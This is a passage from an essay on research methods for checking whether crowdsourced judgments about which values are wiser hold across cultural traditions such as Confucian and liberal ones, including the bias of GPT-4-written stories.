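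Researchers could instead keep an arrow only if most raters in each tradition support it. That would reasonably test for a shared standard, but it lets any one group block an arrow, and someone has to decide which groups count. Nationality would be a poor guide, given how much people within each country disagreed in Zhang and colleagues' survey. Asking raters which texts, teachers and practices shaped them, and letting them name more than one tradition, would be better. The researchers should choose the groups before they see the votes, because with enough groups, some will differ by chance.

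Testing this would also take many more votes. With 200 raters from a tradition, the result for one pair would usually be within about seven percentage points of that tradition's real opinion. Covering three traditions and both directions of the story would take 1,200 votes for each pair, whereas the trial averaged 15 or fewer for each arrow.

Even with separate counts, we wouldn't know what each group meant by "wiser". In *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds*, researchers asked people in different societies which way of making a decision they would use themselves, which they thought wisest, and which most people from their culture would use. The researchers expected people to call their own preference the wisest. Raters of values could answer the same kinds of questions. If a Confucian who prefers discipline judges curiosity wiser for this boy, his judgment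 probably reflects more than his own preference.

### Ask people who know both traditions

Breaking down votes by tradition shows whether two groups agree, but not which is right when they disagree. MacIntyre would put that question to people who have learned both traditions the way people learn a first language. Researchers might look for the children of mixed marriages, people who moved to another country as teenagers, or converts who still have friends in the community they left.

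Candidates would first have to explain each tradition's view of a case, such as why a parent should insist on homework, since knowing two languages isn't enough to qualify them. Members of each tradition would then judge, without knowing who wrote the explanation of their view, whether it could have come from one of their own. Only candidates who passed for both traditions would compare the values. They would also give their reasons, because researchers may learn more from a few dozen careful explanations than from a percentage.

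Converts are biased because they have already decided that one side is better, so the study should include people who moved in each direction and people who never chose between the two traditions. If they mostly agree whichever tradition they started in, that would be better evidence of a shared standard than anything in the trial. If those who moved from A to B favour B's values and those who moved from B to A favour A's, their experience hasn't given them a neutral view. They might still agree about some contexts, and the arrows for those contexts should be kept.

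### Let each tradition write the story

GPT-4 wrote all the stories that raters read in the trial, and it may have been biased towards certain values. When Zhang and colleagues gave everyday requests to 21 newer language models, the answers in English were almost always secular and favoured self-expression. The models' scores matched those of only 41 per cent of the people surveyed. A model with this bias could easily make following one's passions sound like progress.

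Better instructions would make a model give traditional answers more often. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15 per cent of the sets included a traditional one, compared with 60 per cent when they asked for four answers that represented diverse values. But a traditional answer from a language model may still be an outsider's idea of tradition, so it would be safer to have members of each tradition write the stories, or at least correct them.

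Researchers could then show every version to raters from every tradition. In a Confucian version of the move to curiosity, a father might notice that his son copies characters without trying to understand them, and remember that Confucius wouldn't teach a student like that. In a liberal version, the son might discover what he wants to do with his life.

If liberals and Confucians each accept only their own version, both support the arrow, but for different reasons. The values card would need to record those reasons, because they may not both apply in other cases, such as the son whose parents want him in the family shop. If each group also accepts the other's version, they share some of the reasons too, and a developer could rely on the arrow in more cases.
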